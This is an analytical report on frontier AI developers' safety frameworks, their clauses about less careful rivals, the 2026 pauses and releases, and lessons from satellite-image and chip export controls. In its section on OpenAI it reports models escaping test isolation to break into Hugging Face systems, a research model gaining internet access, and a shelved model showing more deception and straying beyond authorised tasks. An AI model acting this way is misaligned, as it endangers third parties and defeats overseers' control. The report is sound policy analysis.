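OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools available.
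2. They compare the results with scores chosen in advance as signs of High or Critical capability.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

The scores inform the decision but don't determine it. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more capability out of the model. A High model needs safeguards before release, such as refusal training, monitoring and limits on access. A Critical model needs them during development too. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

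In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its protections against weapons misuse include filters that block dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model's weights.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas, before the company generally releases a model that reaches one, a company governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. An analysis of the April 2026 update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

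### The clauses about rivals

| Company | Latest version | Position if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | It will carry out its own plan, but "cannot commit" to its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly |

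OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

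Anthropic's policy makes some of its commitments depend on what rivals do:

- If Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them, and delay its work until it does.
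- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it but need not delay.

The first two cases don't cover a situation in which rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Neither duty to delay applies then, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

Google's position, as ConductAtlas paraphrases it, describes benefits but sets no conditions for lowering safeguards. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google went further and warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

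These provisions became broader over time. Anthropic wrote that its first policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The policy made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. A broader exception, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

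AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, as restricting a model's development and deployment according to its risk level. OpenAI presented the clause about rivals as one of the changes in its April 2025 update.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the commitment to pause. Semafor described the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

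### Does restraint by one firm lower the risk?

Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it loosened its policy in anticipation of what rivals might do.

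Critics fear that if firms are allowed to loosen their safeguards in response to rivals, the least careful firm will set the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 80%, the clause might let OpenAI drop to 85%. If another company then released a similar model that stopped only 50%, OpenAI could argue for 55%. OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the worst firm's each time, but the general standard would fall.

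OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this. How much depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model refuses least, so a second careless model may add little once the first is available. Accidents add up differently. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a careful firm's has a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is

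1 − 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%

If the careful firm relaxes to its rival's level, this becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2.0%

The rival's carelessness is a poor excuse here, because each company's models can go wrong independently.

Other critics doubt that the policies bind the companies much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, though he prefers that it do so openly rather than break them silently later.

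The rewritten policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse in private. If it justifies going ahead largely because other firms' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company must also explain how it compared itself with competitors. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report covered both its total risk and the risk it added to that from other developers. Covering added risk does not mean that Anthropic lowered a safeguard because of it.

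OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any use, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has never used the clause. The lack of an announcement from Google is weaker evidence, because Google's position, as ConductAtlas describes it, doesn't require one.

### OpenAI holds back

OpenAI had reason to slow down in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, some of its models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a forthcoming model.

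| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Possible Critical cyber capabilities |
| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
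| Reported 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) was still on hold, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

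It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, which fits the rule only if those controls already met a Critical standard, and the 2025 framework had not defined one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then it already had a model that might fall under the rule.

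On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI expected these limits to block some legitimate defensive work. Crossing the highest threshold delayed and restricted the model's release but did not prevent it. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough.

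The second pause, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, lasted 11 days. During the pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

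These decisions are evidence against the claim that no company will hold back alone, but they are weaker evidence about the clause on rivals. The pauses were short, and OpenAI had its own strong reasons to prevent another break-in. It shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. None of the decisions shows what OpenAI would do if a less careful competitor were months ahead.

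OpenAI does not want to rely on individual firms to restrain themselves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone could fall behind. It proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, but did not specify where the first threshold would be or how developers would pass it.

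### Anthropic crosses its own line

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling counts. A day earlier, the company's report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model had said, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true.

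METR had reached a similar view of the trend. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

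Anthropic had reworded that threshold on 8 July. The new wording excludes cases in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant or slows. The company said it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reason is plausible, but a developer that can revise a threshold while approaching it has a good deal of control over when it crosses.

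The finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, and the company has not publicly announced a pause. The versions of its policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026 had both a threshold for AI research and a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. The 2026 policy calls for extensive records of internal AI development, closer checks on the models' behaviour and ambitious security research. It also requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering a model over the threshold. Anthropic could argue that the review requirement does not apply yet, because it attributed the finding to expected progress and said its newest model had not crossed the threshold.

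The duties to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence either that no competitor is close to such a model or that all who are close have strong safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, and rivals have reasons to keep the relevant facts secret. So does Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as the current version on 2 December.

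## Which lessons carry over from satellite images to AI?

American limits on satellite images prevented less and less harm as foreign companies began to sell similar images. Limits on AI models face the same problem because models spread easily as files, though it is less severe for limits on AI chips, which few companies can make. The United States eventually dropped most of its limits on satellite images and left its armed forces to adapt. Doing the same with AI would be riskier, because adapting may take longer and involve far more people.

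### Published comparisons

*The Commercial-National Security Dilemma* (Merten, 2025) recommends the current American satellite rules as a blueprint for other technologies with civilian and military uses. According to Merten, officials helped both companies and security agencies by loosening controls and buying more commercial images. Merten would not simply repeat this for AI, because American AI policy already favoured companies in 2025. Merten would prioritise better enforcement of existing chip controls, since Chinese companies could rent American chips remotely. Merten also notes that bills to close this gap did not take the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan into account.

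James Lewis's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, is more pessimistic about controls. Lewis argues that American restrictions on satellites, encryption, computers and drones caused American companies to lose markets and helped create foreign rivals. Turkey, for example, developed its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any. Lewis expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip industry. The satellite example is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns sales of whole satellites, and there is little evidence that limits on image resolution created foreign competitors.

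*GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) examines a limit on another satellite technology. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, leaving it accurate to about 101 m, compared with 16 m for the military service. Engineers worked around this by placing a receiver at a known location, measuring the error there and broadcasting a correction to nearby receivers. Porteous and Kaplan still consider the policy useful because it gave the military time to learn to jam GPS in a single war zone and to begin developing a more secure signal. They caution that no single government office controls AI the way the Pentagon controlled GPS, and that AI changes much faster.

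### Point by point

The table compares the two technologies. Its last column is an inference from their histories, not a published finding.

| Feature | Satellite images | AI | Effect on AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | The picture a customer receives | Usually the computing that goes in | Easier to apply early, harder to keep accurate |
| Suppliers | Satellites in more than 40 foreign countries by 2020 | One to three companies at many steps of chipmaking; over a dozen strong model developers | Easier for chips, harder for models |
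| Undoing a release | Sold images remain, but go out of date | Companies can withdraw hosted models but not published weights | Easier for hosted models, harder for open-weight ones |
| Adapting | Armed forces can hide or move equipment | Many organisations must improve their defences | Harder, because limits must last longer |
| A second supplier | Adds little harm | Adds little to misuse, but brings its own risk of accidents | Easier to justify |

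A regulator can check a limit on image resolution by measuring the images on sale, as NOAA did for Israel, but nobody can work out a model's training compute from its answers. Governments still use compute thresholds because they can apply them before a model is trained. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a test of abilities may come too late, since someone may already have stolen the model. Ansari adds that compute is easier to detect, count and withhold than abilities or training data.

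The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of making them, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). AI models have more developers; Porteous and Kaplan count more than a dozen that are not far behind the leaders. A company whose model is restricted therefore faces competition, much as satellite companies did under image limits.

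A satellite picture soon loses much of its military value, but a copied model keeps working. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer therefore could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, once people can run a capable model on their own machines, nobody can enforce its safeguards or verify what they use it for.

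A company can withdraw a model it hosts itself. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide, and asks whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

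Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the order points towards a system in which different countries get different versions of the same American AI. For years, American satellite companies similarly supplied full-resolution images to the US government and coarser ones to ordinary customers.

Armed forces can respond to sharper satellite images by covering equipment or moving it between predictable passes. Adapting to AI would involve many more organisations. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests preparing essential services for AI-driven cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urges more such work alongside limits on what models can do. AI can also help with defence, and Anthropic first gave Mythos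 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. But Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

Once one company sells half-metre pictures of an airbase, a second seller gives an adversary little except more frequent pictures. Another AI model may likewise give a criminal little, but it brings its own risk of accidents. Limits on AI therefore have a justification that limits on satellite images lacked.

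### A simple model of substitution

A small model shows how much foreign supply matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let H be the harm that would follow if nobody restricted a product, s the share of the restricted demand that other suppliers meet, and L the cost of the limit, such as lost sales. Then

harm prevented = (1 − s) × H

and the limit is worth having only if this is more than L. Suppose H is 100 and L is 20:

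| Share met elsewhere (s) | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The limit breaks even when s is 0.8.

The June 2026 order was close to the first case, at least for the behaviour that prompted it. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and it did not claim that rivals could match Mythos 5's strongest abilities.

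Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a simulated cyberattack that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten tries and an earlier Mythos model in three. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better. The article acknowledges that such results do not prove that models are equally capable, and concludes that an export control can gain time but not provide safety.

Chips are probably nearer the second case. Huawei, smugglers and foreign data centres meet part of Chinese demand, but Chinese developers still want more chips than they can get. No good estimate of s exists for either chips or models. For models, one rough indicator is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many of them. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This suggests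 that they satisfy many ordinary users, but it doesn't show that they have the abilities governments want to restrict.

An average over all customers can also hide how easily the dangerous ones find another supplier. The limit on images of Israel hampered archaeologists who relied on free maps, while anyone with money and a willing seller could buy sharper French images. If 40% of all customers can find another supplier but 90% of the dangerous ones can, a limit prevents only about a tenth of the harm.

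The limit itself may raise s. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that broad bans push buyers towards foreign chips and encourage manufacturers to design products without American parts. A government that counts only this year's lost sales therefore underestimates L.

### When delay is worth the cost

A limit can be worthwhile even if other suppliers will eventually meet all the demand. Suppose H is 100 a year, L is 20 a year, and s rises as rivals catch up:

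| Year | s | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 and after | 1 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

A government that drops the limit after two years gains 50. If it keeps the limit for five years, it loses 10 overall.

This calculation assumes that harm prevented in one year does not happen in the next, but some attackers may wait. Suppose instead that H is a single total of 100, everyone who means harm attacks once, as soon as they can, and s stays at 0.4 for two years before reaching 1. The limit then lets through 40 units of harm immediately and postpones 60. If defenders do nothing, those 60 occur two years later, and the government has spent 40 only to delay them. If defenders use the two years to make attacks 70% less harmful, the postponed harm falls from 60 to 18. The limit then prevents 42 units at a cost of 40, which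 is barely worth it.

Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the ability's spread, or by forecasting the ability earlier so that defenders can start sooner. The history of GPS supports the general idea, since the military used the years in which it limited civilian accuracy to develop a replacement for that limit. But the Pentagon controlled both the limit and the replacement, whereas no single body could organise a comparable response to AI.

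### Is there room for a compute limit?

Researchers studying computer exports in 1995 looked for a limit between the computing power a hostile country could get anyway and the least it needed for the next important military use. Barnett's conditions for a training ban are a similar test, because they fail once someone can train a dangerous model below the limit or on an unmonitored cluster.

A rough calculation shows how long such a limit might last. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most data centres down to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. A cluster of that size, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the lower figure, the compute a developer might use for training without being noticed. The upper figure is the least compute that a dangerous ability needs. Nobody knows it, so the table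 uses two possible values and shows how long algorithmic progress would take to bring the ability within reach of a cluster this size.

| Compute the ability needs today | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 37 months | 18 months |

These times are probably too long, because faster chips would let a building of the same size do more computing. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over several small clusters, which Barnett considers one of the main ways around a limit. New dangerous abilities could still appear in larger models, just as new military uses kept appearing for faster computers. A government might then be able to limit those abilities even after losing control of the older ones.

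For a limit on access to a finished model, the lower figure is the capability of the best model anyone can download. Finding the software flaws in Amazon's report required less than that, since Kimi K2.7 could find them too. Mythos 5's strongest abilities may have been above it. By this test, the government had a better case for restricting Mythos 5 than for restricting Fable 5.

### Six ways to design a threshold

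Indexing a limit to foreign availability has a long record, and NOAA adopted the method for new satellites in 2020 at the industry's suggestion. It depends on someone checking the market. NOAA seldom did, so the limit on images of Israel fell about eight years behind the market. For AI, the main weakness of indexing is that foreign availability can make a limit useless without making the technology safe. If a foreign company published a model that could help make a pathogen, indexing would let American companies release similar models while defenders were still catching up.

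Temporary conditions make officials justify any limit they want to keep. Most of the first temporary conditions under the same 2020 rule expired on schedule, even though foreign radar had not caught up. Porteous and Kaplan also favour interim limits, but complain that research into more durable AI safeguards gets too little funding. The satellite rule's three years would be a very long time for AI, since the compute needed for an ability might fall a thousandfold in that time, but a much shorter period might end before hospitals and power companies had improved their defences.

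Many researchers would let officials update a threshold without new legislation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviews at least once a year, because a threshold can become too strict as well as too loose. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, and cite the European Commission's power to change its compute figure as a model. The American record is discouraging. The government neglected reviews of the Israel limit and based the 2002 computer limit on a mistaken forecast. An AI regulator would also depend heavily on developers, who know best how much compute their new methods save.

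Thresholds set relative to the frontier rise with the largest models, so they continue to cover only a few companies. Belfield describes compute thresholds this way. Officials similarly kept raising the export limit on computers to stay ahead of mass-market machines. The weakness of this approach, as Toner also argues, is that the threshold rises while a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to develop every year.

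Combining several measures can close some gaps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that tracking several properties of a chip would make tampering harder and help regulators if AI came to depend on different inputs. The American chip rules combined speed and density but did not cover memory, so Nvidia's H20 fell outside them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use compute alone as the trigger and keep memory and link speeds for later checks, because a complicated trigger is harder to apply consistently. Applicants find NOAA's satellite comparisons hard to predict, which illustrates this concern.

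An agreement between states can reduce s directly, because it binds other suppliers. Edward McGaffigan wanted one for satellite images in the 1990s, but no general agreement followed. The largest precedent is CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) finds that such regimes tend to control more and more products, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. CoCom also failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of them, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that Chinese companies can.

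An agreement among suppliers is more promising for chips than for AI models, because the most important chip companies are in the United States and friendly countries or territories. An agreement on models would have to include China, which is a leading supplier.

### Proposals for international compute limits

Some researchers want governments to limit domestic AI training as well as exports. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four are a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

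| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s |

The last two cluster figures are conversions from limits on processing speed. The compute thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher's ban would forbid a training run as large as the one for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's would allow runs more than 200 times larger. Under Barnett's version of Scher's plan, people could keep using existing models, but governments would restrict research into more efficient training.

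Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks:

- Inspectors would make sure that monitored data centres followed the rules. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, repeat part of a declared training run to check it, and cut the power as a last resort.
- Governments would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stop production at any factory they could not track.
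- Investigators would search for hidden data centres with satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and informants.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as limits fall. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12 m container. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample.

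All three cluster limits in the table are at or below 1,000 H100s, which is too small to enforce by satellite. Enforcement would have to rely mostly on records of chip sales. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check how each country regulated its largest training runs. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. This incentive is strong as long as a few allied companies make the chips, but it would weaken as Chinese production grew. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if better methods let developers train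 leading models cheaply.

Critics doubt the nuclear comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Toner adds that AI controls would have to become more intrusive every year, as nuclear controls would if building a bomb took less uranium each year.

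Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. He does not expect leaders to accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they feared a catastrophe. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check on each other and what would happen after a violation.

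A narrower agreement, covering only AI misuse by groups such as terrorists, may be easier to reach. American and Chinese experts have met unofficially since 2019, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays on whether the two governments could cooperate against such misuse. Both governments have reason to fear these groups, and they could share warnings or screen customers without limiting their own training runs.
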